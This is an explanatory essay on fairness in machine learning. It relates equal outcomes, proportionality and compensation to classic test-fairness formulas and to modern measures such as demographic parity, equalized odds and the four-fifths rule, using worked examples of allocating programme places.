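# Distributive justice in machine learning: equal outcomes, proportionality and compensation for historical disadvantage

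## What is shared, and three rules for sharing it

Distributive justice concerns how a society shares benefits and burdens among its people. Taxes, schools, hospitals and labour laws all affect who gets what, and philosophers have long argued about which distributions are morally better. Machine learning raises the same question. A machine learning model is a statistical model that a computer fits to past cases to predict new ones, and institutions use these predictions to sort people. Banks use them to decide who gets a loan, employers whom to interview, courts whom to release on bail, and hospitals whom to enrol in a care programme. Approvals and mistakes are often distributed unevenly across groups.

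There are three recurring rules for fair shares. Under *equal outcomes*, groups should receive a benefit or burden at the same rate, whatever their measured differences. Under *proportionality*, shares should match some quantity, such as qualification, contribution, number of people or strength of claim. Under *compensation*, shares should make up for disadvantage that past injustice has caused.

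An institution that distributes something cannot avoid following some rule. *Distributive Justice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that a government that leaves the current distribution alone is judging it better than the available alternatives. A bank that lends to the applicants it predicts are most likely to repay has likewise adopted a principle of distribution, even if nobody at the bank thinks of it that way. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) breaks the choice into parts: what the system distributes, between whom, which subgroups to compare, and what pattern the shares should follow. Equal outcomes, proportionality and compensation address only the pattern.

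### Equality, proportion and repair

The simplest principle gives everybody the same. Its usual defence is that people are moral equals and that equal shares of goods express this best. Applying the principle requires choosing a unit of measurement and a time frame. The unit matters because if each person receives four oranges and six apples, some pairs of people would both gain by swapping fruit. The time frame could require equal wealth at some starting point or equal income every year. The most common objection to strict equality is that it can leave everybody poorer if the prospect of higher pay leads people to produce more. That objection helped to inspire the American philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, a form of maximin, the rule that picks the option in which the worst-off group does best.

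*Equality* (2001), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also describes a weaker form of equality, the presumption of equality, under which everyone gets an equal share unless whoever favours unequal shares can justify them. Complaints about a model's approval rates often fit this pattern, in that the gap does not prove an injustice but the bank owes an explanation for it. A bank cannot divide approval equally among applicants, though, because each applicant either gets the loan or does not. The demand for equality therefore applies to groups instead of individuals, as a demand for equal approval rates.

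Aristotle wrote in *Nicomachean Ethics* that people quarrel over shares when equals get unequal shares or unequals get equal ones. His remedy was to divide goods in proportion to the relevant quality, so that someone with twice as much of the quality as another person gets twice as much of the good. In symbols, X/Y = X′/Y′, where X and Y are the amounts of the quality that two people have and X′ and Y′ are their shares. Business partners follow this formula when they divide common funds in the ratio of what each put in. Equal shares are the special case in which everyone has the same amount of the quality.

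The formula does not specify which quality counts as merit. Aristotle wrote that everyone agrees shares should follow merit in some sense, but democrats mean free status, oligarchs mean wealth or noble birth, and aristocrats mean excellence. His example in the *Politics* is that scarce flutes should go to the best players. In machine learning, the quality is usually whatever the model predicts, such as loan repayment, so whoever chooses the prediction target also chooses what counts as merit.

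Aristotle distinguished repairing wrongs from dividing goods. A judge who hears a case of fraud treats the parties as equals, regardless of which is the better person, and restores equality between them by taking the gain from one to make good the loss of the other. *Justice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates this corrective justice with a theft. Bill steals Alice's computer and must return it, even if Alice was richer than she deserved to be, and even if taking a computer from the still richer Charles would produce a fairer spread of wealth. If Alice had lost the computer in a boating accident, she would have no claim of this kind.

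*Black Reparations*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick's standard to determine how much a wrongdoer owes. Under this standard, compensation is full when it leaves a person no worse off than she would otherwise have been. Nozick's definition covers any loss, including an insured accident, but the entry reserves "reparations" for losses caused by a wrong. Compensation as a rule for models is closer to reparations in this sense, because the disadvantage it addresses comes from injustice.

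Unlike Bill, however, a lender may not have committed the wrong, and today's applicants may be descendants of the people who suffered it. *Black Reparations* gives two arguments for how slavery in the United States bears on descendants. The harm argument holds that slavery began an unbroken chain of harms that reaches black Americans now alive, and the inheritance argument holds that they have inherited an unpaid claim. The harm argument is more directly relevant to a model's data, because a persisting harm can appear there as a lower rate of qualification, whereas an inherited claim would stand even if the groups were now equally qualified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on equality lists compensation for discrimination, with affirmative action as its example, among the factors that can justify unequal shares. On that view, a past wrong can be a reason for a third party,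 such as a lender that did not commit it, to give a group more of something it is already dividing.

The rules can also be combined. *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* (2026) considers models that memorise some groups' data more than others', even when trained under privacy protection, which exposes members of those groups to a greater risk of privacy attacks. Its criterion requires the ratio of a group's positive prediction rate to its memorisation cost to be the same for all groups. This applies Aristotle's proportion as a form of compensation, though for a present burden rather than a historical one. The paper treats this as a second-best remedy for cases where developers cannot equalise the memorisation itself.

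### Decisions and performance

A model distributes both decisions, such as who gets a loan, a job or release from custody, and performance, meaning how well it works for each group. *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (Lazar and Stone, 2023) gives the example of exam invigilation software that works worse for darker skin, partly because cameras are designed with lighter skin as the norm. Darker-skinned students get a worse product whatever examiners do with its alerts.

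Analysts measure a system's performance with a confusion table, which sorts people into four cells by whether they have a trait and whether the system's decision about them is positive. Here the trait is being qualified for a training programme, and a positive decision gives the person a place on it.

| | Gets a place | Gets no place |
|---|---|---|
| **Qualified** | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
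| **Not qualified** | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

"Positive" means only that the system flags the person. In a loan model the flag is welcome, and in a fraud detector it is not. Several quantities follow from the cells:

- The *base rate* is the share of a group that has the trait: (TP + FN) divided by everyone in the group.
- The *true positive rate* is the share of people with the trait whom the system flags: TP / (TP + FN). The remainder is the false negative rate.
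- The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the trait whom the system flags: FP / (FP + TN).
- *Accuracy* is the share of all decisions that match the truth: (TP + TN) divided by everyone in the group.

The *predictive value* of a positive decision, TP / (TP + FP), is the share of positive decisions that are correct. The best-known formal fairness measures each require one or more such rates to be equal across groups.

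### Sixty places

Suppose the programme has 60 places. Groups A and B each send 100 applicants, and 60 of those in A and 30 of those in B are qualified, so the base rates are 60% and 30%. Suppose also the programme has a perfect predictor, which identifies every qualified applicant and nobody else. There are still 90 qualified applicants for 60 places, so the programme must reject 30 of them.

Equal outcomes gives each group 30 places, because the groups are the same size. Proportionality to the number qualified divides the places in the ratio 60 to 30, so A gets 40 and B gets 20. If 40 members of B would have been qualified without past exclusion, compensation changes the ratio to 60 to 40, so A gets 36 and B gets 24. This calculation applies the proportional rule to the numbers that would have been qualified without the exclusion.

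| Rule | Places (A, B) | True positive rate (A, B) | Accuracy (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal outcomes | 30, 30 | 50%, 100% | 70%, 100% |
| Proportionality | 40, 20 | 67%, 67% | 80%, 90% |
| Compensation | 36, 24 | 60%, 80% | 76%, 94% |

Each way of dividing the places also affects how well the programme performs for each group. Under equal outcomes, a qualified member of B is certain of a place and a qualified member of A has an even chance. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out more generally that demographic parity, or equal rates of positive decisions across groups, can hold while a system treats the groups differently. Proportionality equalises the true positive rates but not accuracy, because A has more qualified people for the programme to turn away. All three divisions give every place to a qualified person, so both groups always have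 a false positive rate of zero and a predictive value of 100%, and an auditor who checked only those two figures would find no difference between the rules.

A proportional split depends on which quantity is used. If the programme had divided places in proportion to the number of applicants instead of the number qualified, proportionality would also have given 30 and 30.

The three rules conflict even when there are enough places for every qualified applicant. With 90 places, proportionality would admit all of them. Equal outcomes would take 45 people from each group, refusing 15 qualified members of A and admitting 15 unqualified members of B. Compensation would take 54 from A and 36 from B, refusing six qualified members of A and admitting six unqualified members of B.

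Theories of justice mostly describe an ideal distribution among individuals, while fairness measures compare groups. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) explains this mismatch by noting that real systems always miss the ideal, and group measures test whether the misses fall unfairly on some group. If the ideal in this example is a place for everyone who is qualified, 30 qualified people go without one. Under equal outcomes, all 30 are from A. Under proportionality, 20 are from A and 10 from B, and under compensation, 24 are from A and 6 from B.

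The predictor is right about all 200 applicants. The unequal true positive rates come from the decisions alone, since the programme turns away people whom its staff know to be qualified. Scholars disagree about how far to separate prediction from decision. *On the advantages of distinguishing between predictive and allocative fairness* treats biased predictions and unjust allocations as distinct problems that need different solutions. Lazar and Stone also hold that a model's performance raises its own question of justice, and they give two practical reasons for keeping that question separate. If engineers judge a model by the decisions it will lead to, it is circular to cite the model later in defence of those decisions. Engineers who adjust predictions to fit their own idea of a just society may also bypass the democratic process. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) takes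 the opposing view that fairness concerns what decisions do to people's lives and is therefore a property of the entire system.

The example partly supports each side. Even with perfect prediction for both groups, the places could be divided in different ways, so testing the predictor alone could not have settled the division. But poor prediction undermines any rule that relies on it. Suppose the predictor still finds all 60 qualified members of A but only 20 of the 30 in B. Staff who divide the places in proportion to the numbers it finds will give 45 to A and 15 to B. The true positive rates are then 75% and 50%, but the staff will think they have treated the groups alike.

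### The information each rule requires

To apply equal outcomes, a programme needs to know how many people from each group applied, but not how qualified they are. It must still rank people within each group, but the ranking does not affect the split between groups. The split is therefore unaffected by bias in the record of who is qualified, but also by real differences between groups. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (Binns, 2017) considers systems that predict reoffending. If men reoffend more often than women, enforcing equal rates could keep women in prison longer even though they are less likely to reoffend.

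Proportionality requires a measure of merit that people have good reason to trust. In practice the measure is often an institutional record, such as arrests or managers' ratings. *Egalitarianism* (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts a reason for suspicion from the eighteenth-century philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who argued that people mistake inequalities produced by institutions for natural ones and then cite them to justify the same institutions. Binns draws a similar lesson about base rates from the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, who argues that statistical facts are often facts about how people choose to act. Anyone who relies on such a fact should first ask whether people can justify having made it true.

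The figure of 30 for group B could reflect either a measurement error or a past injustice. Perhaps 40 members of B are qualified and the record misses ten of them. Proportionality applied to the true number then gives 36 places to A and 24 to B, so 60% of the qualified people in each group get a place. This correction requires a better measure but no appeal to history. Alternatively, the record may be right, and ten people lack the qualification because somebody shut them out of the schools that teach it. A better measure would not change the count in that case, so the argument for 36 and 24 has to rest on compensation.

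Compensation requires a counterfactual history, an estimate of how things would have gone without the wrong. Nozick wrote that rectification should use the best such estimate. *Who Owes What?* (2021), a set of course notes from Pomona College, goes through the objections of the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. Nobody knows what choices people would have made without the injustice, so a freed worker's estate might have grown large or come to nothing. Different people would now be alive. It is also unclear why one should imagine away a single injustice and leave all the others in place. Miller (2024), in *Compensation for Historic Injustice*, adds the question of whether the victims' own response to the wrong should affect the amount owed.

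These doubts matter because B's share of the places depends heavily on the estimate. If *c* is the number of B's applicants who would have been qualified, B gets 60 × *c* / (60 + *c*) places. An estimate of 30 gives B 20 places, an estimate of 40 gives it 24, and an estimate of 60 gives it 30. The estimate alone can therefore move the result from the proportional division to the equal one. Someone who defends equal outcomes by arguing that the groups would have been equally qualified without past exclusion is arguing from compensation, and needs evidence that *c* is 60.

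Even a sound estimate determines only the group's total. Compared with proportionality, compensation moves four places from A to B. Pomona College's notes illustrate the question of who should bear such a loss with the example of Harry, who innocently pays $100 for a bicycle that the seller had stolen. It is not obvious that Harry, rather than the thief, should bear the loss. The four members of A who lose their places may be as innocent as Harry. The four extra places go to members of B who qualified despite the exclusion, while the ten it kept from qualifying still get nothing.

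## The first formulas: test fairness, 1966 to 1976

American psychologists wrote the first mathematical definitions of group fairness in the 1960s, for the tests that colleges and employers used to choose applicants. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prompted this work. Title VI barred racial discrimination by bodies that received federal money, including universities. Title VII barred employers with 15 or more staff from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, match the formulas of that period with those now common in machine learning. A test score corresponds to a model's output, and college grades or job performance correspond to the trait the model predicts.

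There was no settled way to tell whether a test discriminated. In 1964 an Illinois examiner found that Motorola had discriminated against Leon Myart, a black applicant, because its five-minute screening test took no account of deprived backgrounds. The state's supreme court then found that Myart had passed the test, and declined to rule on whether it was fair. In Griggs v. Duke Power Company (1971), the US Supreme Court allowed challenges to hiring practices that harmed a protected group, even if the employer had not meant to discriminate. The employer could defend a practice by showing that it was related to the job. Camilli (2006) adds in *Test fairness* that the Act did not require preferential treatment to correct an existing imbalance. *Fair Employment Implication for HRD The Case of Washington vs Davis* (1977) quotes a judicial statement that the Act does not require anyone to be hired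 simply because of past discrimination. The law therefore worked much like the presumption of equality, with job-relatedness as the accepted justification for unequal hiring rates.

### Errors of prediction

In *Test Bias*, Cleary (1966), who worked for the Educational Testing Service, the producer of the SAT college entrance test, called a test biased with respect to a group if its predictions for that group were consistently too high or too low. The predictions come from a regression line, ŷ = a + bx, where x is an applicant's test score and ŷ is the college grade expected from past results. A line fitted to everyone may be consistently wrong in one direction for one group. If black students earned better grades than the line predicted from their scores, a college that relied on it would reject some who could have done the work.

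Cleary compared black and white students at three integrated colleges, identifying their race from admissions records, a list from the civil rights organisation NAACP and class photographs. At the two eastern colleges she found no significant difference between the groups' regression lines. At the south-western college the lines differed, but the SAT overpredicted black students' grades, so the slight bias was in their favour. In *Test Bias*, Temp (1971) made a similar comparison at 13 institutions. In *Bias in Selection*, a report for the American College Testing Program, Nancy Cole concluded from these and other studies that the minority regression line was very rarely parallel to the majority's and above it.

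These results show that the test is fair only if grades are a fair measure. Hutchinson and Mitchell suggest that the SAT may be biased, but less so than grades. Cleary's criterion also sets no limit on how far the groups' admission rates may differ. If one regression line fits both groups, a college may admit the applicants with the highest predicted grades, regardless of how many come from each group. If the lines differ, the college must use a separate line for each group, so a rule for judging individuals can require it to record their race.

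The psychologist Robert Guion took a similar view of hiring in 1966. He held that unfair discrimination occurs when people with equal chances of succeeding in a job have unequal chances of getting it. Cole objected that rules like Cleary's and Guion's favor the institution over the applicant. When a test predicts poorly for a group, even its most able members get middling predictions, and few of them are selected.

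### The number selected and the number qualified

In 1971 the psychologist Robert Thorndike pointed out that selection with a test that satisfies Cleary's criterion can still reject many people who would have succeeded. Cole worked through one of his cases, with 100 minority and 400 majority applicants for 100 openings. The minority's average test score is one standard deviation lower. Because each point on the test predicts only half a point of performance, the gap in average performance is half as large. Half of the majority and 31% of the minority could succeed. The same regression line fits both groups, so the test is unbiased by Cleary's criterion. But selecting the applicants with the highest predicted performance admits 23.9% of the majority and only 4.5% of the minority.

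Later evidence suggests that such cases are common. Camilli cites a 2002 finding by Chung-Yan and Cronshaw that white and African American applicants typically differed by one standard deviation on cognitive tests used in hiring. They differed by a third of a standard deviation in job performance, and by only a tenth when employers used objective measures instead of subjective ratings.

Thorndike proposed that the number selected from each group should be proportional to the number who could succeed. In terms of the confusion table, (TP + FP) / (TP + FN) should be equal across groups. In the training programme with 60 places and a perfect predictor, this *constant-ratio rule* gives 40 places to A and 20 to B, so that each group gets places for two-thirds of its members who could succeed (40/60 = 20/30). The rule is a form of proportionality, and philosophers have recently taken an interest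 in a related condition, base-rate tracking.

The numerator includes false positives, so the ratio depends on how many places a group gets and not on who fills them. Suppose the predictor still identifies A's 60 qualified applicants exactly. In B it flags 60 people, but only 30 are qualified, and it cannot distinguish them from the other 30. If staff fill B's 20 places by lot from the flagged applicants, they can expect to admit 10 qualified people. B's ratio is still 20/30, or two thirds, but its true positive rate is 10/30, or one third. A qualified member of A is now twice as likely to be admitted as a qualified member of B.

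Cole's rule of 1973 removes this difference by requiring equal true positive rates. She argued that an applicant who could succeed deserves the same chance of selection whatever group he or she belongs to. In the example, equal rates require 30 places for each group:

| Rule | Places (A, B) | Qualified people admitted (A, B) | Selected ÷ qualified (A, B) | True positive rate (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
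| Highest predicted performance | 60, 0 | 60, 0 | 1.00, 0.00 | 100%, 0% |
| Thorndike | 40, 20 | 40, 10 | 0.67, 0.67 | 67%, 33% |
| Cole | 30, 30 | 30, 15 | 0.50, 1.00 | 50%, 50% |

Selecting the people with the highest predictions selects no one from B, because every flagged member of A is certain to be qualified and every flagged member of B has only a 50% chance. Cole found the same pattern in one of her own cases, where nearly 16% of the minority could have succeeded but neither Cleary's approach nor Guion's selected any of them.

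Under Cole's rule, an institution that predicts badly for a group has to admit more of that group's members, which gives it a reason to find a better test. More of the people admitted will also fail. In the training example, the number of qualified trainees drops from 60 to 45. The drop was smaller in Cole's cases, where the minority made up a fifth of the applicants. At worst, the success rate among those selected fell from 88% under Guion's approach to 81% under hers. She thought the applicant's claim was strongest at public institutions and where each failure does little harm. The 30 qualified members of A who lose out, 15 of them to unqualified members of B, still have a complaint, since the programme's poor predictor is no more their fault than B's.

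In 1973 Robert Linn described another condition, equal predictive value, without recommending it. In the training example, no sensible division that admits anyone from B can satisfy it, because everyone selected from A is qualified and only half of those selected from B are. *The New Definitions of Test Fairness in Selection* (Flaugher, 1973) explained four rival models in non-technical language: Cleary's, Thorndike's, Cole's and one by Richard Darlington.

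### Darlington's correlations

Darlington had put the competing definitions into a common notation in 1971. In it, G is group membership, T is the test score, Y is later performance, and r is the correlation between two of them. He stated four possible conditions on r(GT), the correlation between group and test score. The last column gives the value of r(GT) that each condition requires if r(GY) is 0.2 and r(TY) is 0.5.

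| Related rule | Condition | Required r(GT) |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary | r(GT) = r(GY) / r(TY) | 0.4 |
| Thorndike | r(GT) = r(GY) | 0.2 |
| Cole | r(GT) = r(GY) × r(TY) | 0.1 |
| Equal outcomes | r(GT) = 0 | 0 |

Hutchinson and Mitchell caution that the match with Cleary's rule, and with several modern ones, requires the variables to be jointly normal. Cole noted that her rule satisfies the condition listed beside it.

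Cleary's and Thorndike's conditions conflict. If a test meets both, then r(GY) / r(TY) = r(GY), so r(GY) = r(GY) × r(TY). This is possible only if r(GY) is zero, meaning performance is uncorrelated with group membership, or r(TY) is one, meaning the test predicts performance perfectly. Computer scientists reached similar impossibility results for risk scores in the 2010s.

As the test gets worse, Cleary's condition also requires a higher correlation between group and score, while Cole's requires a lower one. If r(TY) falls to 0.25, Cleary's requires a correlation of 0.8 and Cole's only 0.05. If r(TY) falls below 0.2, Cleary's would require a correlation above one, which no test can have. The correlation Thorndike's condition requires is the geometric mean of the other two, but Darlington warned that a compromise "may end up satisfying nobody".

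He called the condition of zero correlation "starkly simple" and did not discuss it at length. Cole included equal outcomes in what she called the quota model, in which an institution fixes each group's share in advance. For example, half the places might go to men and half to women, or each group's share of a firm's workforce might be proportional to its share of the population.

Darlington's own proposal was that the institution decide openly how much it values selecting members of a particular group. It then selects on Y − kC, where C is 1 for the majority and 0 for the minority, so a minority applicant competes on equal terms with a majority applicant predicted to do k points better. If k is zero, the institution selects by predicted performance alone. In Cole's case with the 100 openings, a k of half a point puts the minority's cutoff on the test a full point below the majority's. This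 cancels the gap in average scores, so 20% of each group get in, compared with 13.3% of the minority under Thorndike's rule and 16.4% under Cole's.

Compensation can take this form, with k as the allowance for past exclusion. But a police force that simply wants officers from every neighbourhood could use the same formula, and the formula doesn't determine how large k should be.

### From parity to utility

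In March 1976 the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted an issue to fair selection. In its lead article, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick tested whether rules that treat groups alike when accepting qualified people also treat them alike when rejecting unqualified people, as they should. Thorndike's rule fails this test. When A gets 40 places and B gets 20, the programme rejects 60 applicants from A, which has 40 unqualified applicants, a ratio of 1.5. It rejects 80 from B, which has 70 unqualified applicants, a ratio of 1.14. Equalising the rejection ratios would give about 49 places to A and 11 to B. The acceptance and rejection versions of the rule agree only if the base rates are equal or each group gets as many places as it has qualified applicants.

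*A Note on the Determination of "Acceptable" Performance in Thorndike's Standard* resolves the paradox by tying "acceptable" performance to the number of places. If there is room for 30% of all applicants, the institution should call "acceptable" the level that 30% of all applicants could reach, so that the number of places equals the number of qualified people. The paper also raises a more damaging problem for Thorndike's rule, because whoever sets the pass mark can make almost any gap in selection rates satisfy it. In the case with 100 openings, the share of minority applicants who could succeed is 0.62 times the majority share. Raising the pass mark by one standard deviation reduces this ratio to 0.42, and lowering the mark by the same amount increases the ratio to 0.82.

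The converse of Cole's rule requires equal true negative rates. Machine learning researchers call the two conditions together equalized odds. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that both can hold when base rates differ, which Petersen and Novick thought impossible. The perfect predictor, which gives the groups 40 and 20 places, satisfies both conditions despite their different base rates. The objection is therefore weaker against Cole than against Thorndike. With an imperfect test, though, cutoffs that satisfy one condition will often violate the other.

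Petersen and Novick concluded that group parity was the wrong aim, and that formulas for it could permit the discrimination their inventors wanted to correct. They proposed maximising expected utility instead. The institution assigns a value to each true positive, false positive, true negative and false negative, weights each value by the probability of that outcome, and chooses the cutoffs with the highest total. Novick and Petersen wanted institutions to assign extra value to outcomes that equalise opportunity or reduce disadvantage.

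In the training programme with the poor predictor for B, suppose a qualified trainee from A is worth 1, one from B is worth w, and everyone else is worth nothing. A place given to a flagged member of B is then worth w/2 on average, so all 60 places go to A if w is below 2 and to B if it is above 2. Scores that varied within each group would make the switch less abrupt, but the result would still depend on w. Camilli considers the approach desirable because it makes values explicit, but difficult to apply because people may not agree on them.

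Hutchinson and Mitchell quote a paper from the period that described the underlying problem as how "to find some rational basis for providing compensatory treatment for the disadvantaged". Novick and Ellis argued in 1977 for considering individual disadvantage instead of group membership. Under this approach, a poor applicant from group A could receive extra weight and a rich applicant from group B might not. This fits the harm argument for reparations better than the inheritance argument, because an inherited claim depends on ancestry, whether or not the descendant is poor.

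### Why the work stalled

In 1976, Hunter and Schmidt related the formulas to ethical theories of individualism and proportional representation. An individualist wants selection to depend on each person's predicted performance, while Thorndike's rule can be read as a quota for each group. The psychologist Arthur Jensen later argued that every alternative to strict individualism was a quota method. Critics said that quotas changed the rules in favour of some groups and encouraged the stereotype that their members were less able.

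The main reply is that selection by test score already has unequal effects. Among people who could do the work, an imperfect test rejects a larger share of those in the lower-scoring group. Camilli supports this with Wightman's figures on US law schools. Of the minority students whom a numbers-only admissions policy would have excluded, between 72% and 88% passed the bar examination. But schools had admitted these students partly on other evidence, so the figures do not show how a random group of rejected applicants would have done.

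A 1979 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, *Comparison of Three Models for Determining Test Fairness*, found no statistical reason to prefer Thorndike's ratio, equal true positive rates or equal predictive value. It tried all three measures on 100 simulated samples of 1,000 people, with both groups drawn from the same population, and they were equally good at identifying the test as fair. The report left the choice to the testing agency's goals. Federal guidelines of 1978 were of little more help. They required employers to show, where feasible, that a test was fair, but described fairness as "a developing concept".

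The same guidelines treated a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as a sign of adverse impact. In Cole's case with 100 openings, the minority's selection rate is 78% of the majority's under her rule, just below the 80% threshold, and 62% under Thorndike's. An employer who adopted either rule could still have had to defend the result.

Quantitative work on fair selection largely stopped after the 1976 journal issue, and test makers turned to bias in individual questions. They regarded a question as unbiased if people of equal ability had the same chance of answering it correctly, whatever their group. *Detecting and Correcting Test Item Bias with a Logistic Response Model* explains that comparing the proportion of each group who answer correctly is not enough, because this assumes the groups have the same distribution of ability. Test makers could run these checks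 against the overall test score, without needing a fair measure of success in college or at work. The checks could improve a test, but they did not address how to divide the places.

To decide whom to refer for jobs, the US Employment Service began in 1981 to convert each applicant's test score into a percentile within his or her own group, a practice known as race-norming. The National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting* lists the groups as black, Hispanic and other, and gives the purpose as preventing test-based referral from harming minority applicants' chances. A single percentile cutoff passes the same share of every group, producing equal outcomes across groups. The service introduced the system without public debate, but it was highly controversial by the mid-1980s, and Congress banned it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

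## Equal outcomes and equal error rates, 2011 to 2017

The US Employment Service had adjusted test scores openly by race. Computer scientists who took up group fairness around 2011 worried more about models that hold no record of race but still treat racial groups differently. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) starts from a newspaper report about a tracking network that sorted website visitors into 66 market segments, using data such as browsing history and shopping habits. Capital One used the segments to decide which credit cards to show each visitor. Deleting race or sex from such data achieves little, because other entries carry the same information. One study the paper cites predicted whether men were gay from the sexual orientation of their male Facebook friends.

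An auditor who cannot rely on deletion can look at the decisions instead. Demographic parity, which many papers call statistical parity or independence, requires

P(Ŷ = 1 | A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | B),

where Ŷ = 1 means a positive decision and A and B are the groups. In the confusion table, (TP + FP) divided by everyone in the group must be the same for both. The formula ignores whether the people selected have the trait, so it is the rule of equal outcomes in mathematical form.

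### The four-fifths rule as a formula

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, took a looser version of parity from the American employment guidelines of 1978. In their definition, a data set shows disparate impact if

P(Ŷ = 1 | B) / P(Ŷ = 1 | A) ≤ 0.8,

where B is the minority. In the training programme with 60 places and 100 applicants from each group, the proportional division of 40 and 20 gives a ratio of 0.5 and fails. B needs at least 27 places to pass, since 27/33 is 0.82 and 26/34 is only 0.76.

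Feldman and colleagues wanted an auditor to be able to check an employer's data without seeing its algorithm. The auditor tries to predict each applicant's group from the other information in the data. If this is impossible, no algorithm that uses the same information can select the groups at very different rates. They measure the prediction by its balanced error rate, the average of the error rates for the two groups, which is 50% for pure guessing. Disparate impact is possible exactly when someone can get this error down to 1/2 − β/8, where β is the share of minority applicants selected. If the employer selects 40% of group A and 20% of group B, the minority, an auditor could guess that everyone selected is from A and everyone rejected is from B. The guess is wrong for 60% of A and 20% of B, an average of 40%, which is below the limit of 47.5%. As β shrinks, the limit approaches 50% and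 the test becomes less useful. Feldman and colleagues warn that a company could exploit this by interviewing many minority applicants without hiring them.

The formula is cruder than the legal idea behind it. It leaves out the employer's defence that a practice is related to the job. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) also argues that the ratio does not establish even a preliminary case, and that tests of statistical significance are better suited to doing so. If an employer hires three of five men and two of five women, the ratio is 0.67, which fails the rule, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 1. If it hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.9, which passes, although chance is a very unlikely explanation for the gap.

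### Careless selection and "fair affirmative action"

Parity fixes how many people an institution selects from each group but not which ones. In one example from Dwork and colleagues, a minority culture steers its most talented students towards engineering and its weaker ones towards finance, while the majority does the reverse. An employer that looks for talent among finance students can hire equal shares of both groups and still get the minority's weaker candidates. A hostile employer could also pick unqualified members of the minority on purpose and later cite their failure as a reason to avoid the group. Dwork and colleagues add that some firms apparently interview enough minority candidates to satisfy an audit but take less care to choose the strongest.

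Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, point out that this can happen without malice, because a model with little training data on one group may select unqualified people from that group and qualified people from the other. They also object that parity rules out even a perfect predictor when the groups' base rates differ.

Dwork and colleagues' own proposal was to treat similar individuals similarly. This requires a measure of the distance between any two people for the task at hand, from 0 if they are alike to 1 if they are entirely different. The model assigns each person a probability of each outcome, and the probabilities for two people may differ by no more than the distance between them. Two loan applicants at a distance of 0.1 could have approval chances of 60% and 70%, but not 50% and 70%. Dwork and colleagues concede that justifying such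 a measure is one of the hardest parts of their framework, and they want it to be public and open to revision.

Treating similar people similarly does not produce equal outcomes if the groups differ. Suppose a tenth of the population belongs to a minority, nearly all of whom have low credit scores, and a lender advertises better terms to people with high scores. Under the similarity condition, the lender can show almost the whole minority the worse advertisement. It could even replace that advertisement with an insulting one, which would drive away most of the minority while losing little of the majority's business. But if the lender must also satisfy parity, it has to treat the minority like the mostly high-scoring majority, and then treat low-scoring members of the majority the same way because they resemble the minority. Everybody then has the same chance of seeing each advertisement,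 whatever their credit score.

Dwork and colleagues' "fair affirmative action" keeps parity but applies the similarity condition only within each group. An algorithm matches each minority member to a mixture of majority members, spreading the matches evenly over the majority and keeping the total distance as small as possible. Each minority member then gets the average treatment of their matches. This protects against the deliberate choice of unqualified people, provided that the distance measure is sound. Dwork and colleagues also consider adjusting the measure, because it may miss potential that people lacked the resources to develop. The strongest members of the minority would then count as similar to the strongest members of the majority. The argument for this adjustment is based on compensation, although the resulting rule requires equal outcomes.

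Critics also object that parity ignores qualification. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) replies that this objection assumes the existing allocation follows merit. It also answers the related charge of inefficiency by citing a review by Holzer and Neumark, who found the empirical case against affirmative action on these grounds weak, and a study in India by Deshpande and Weisskopf, who found no loss of efficiency. These results concern affirmative action programmes and do not show how much exact parity would cost a lender whose groups of borrowers differ widely in repayment. The reply about merit is stronger, but it applies only where the record of merit is unreliable. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) similarly recommends parity when the recorded outcome is flawed or biased, and calls parity misleading when base rates differ.

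### Whether measured differences are real

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, made this dependence explicit. They distinguished the qualities an institution would like to base its decision on (the construct space), the measurements it has (the observed space) and the decisions (the decision space). A college may care about grit, for example, but it can see only the answers to a questionnaire about it. Because nobody can observe the construct space, anyone who calls a decision fair must assume something about that space.

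One possible assumption is "what you see is what you get", under which measurements closely reflect people's real qualities. An institution can then be fair by treating people with similar measurements similarly. The other is "we're all equal", under which the groups have nearly the same distribution of real qualities, so any large gap in the measurements comes from biased measurement. Friedler and colleagues prove that parity is non-discriminatory under the second assumption, meaning that the whole process from qualities to decisions does not push the groups apart. If the groups differ by at most ε in their real qualities and ε′ in the decisions, the distortion between groups is at most max(ε, ε′)/δ, where δ is a small allowance for noise.

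The proof is short because it assumes that the groups begin equal, so if they also end equal, the difference between them has not grown. If the assumption is false, parity discriminates against the group that is better at the task, whose members get worse decisions than less able members of the other group. Friedler and colleagues also allow a second reading of "we're all equal", in which the groups differ but the institution should treat them as equal because the difference comes from circumstances outside people's control. They use one axiom for both readings because the mathematics is the same.

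Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, argue that the two readings need separate moral arguments. They add a further stage, the potential people have at birth, and distinguish two sources of bias. *Life's bias* affects how potential turns into ability, and *measurement bias* affects how ability turns into a record. In a case they take from Binns, women have a worse record of repaying loans than men. The difference may be due to measurement bias, if lenders let men pay late without recording it, or to life's bias, if women are more often single parents and find repayment harder.

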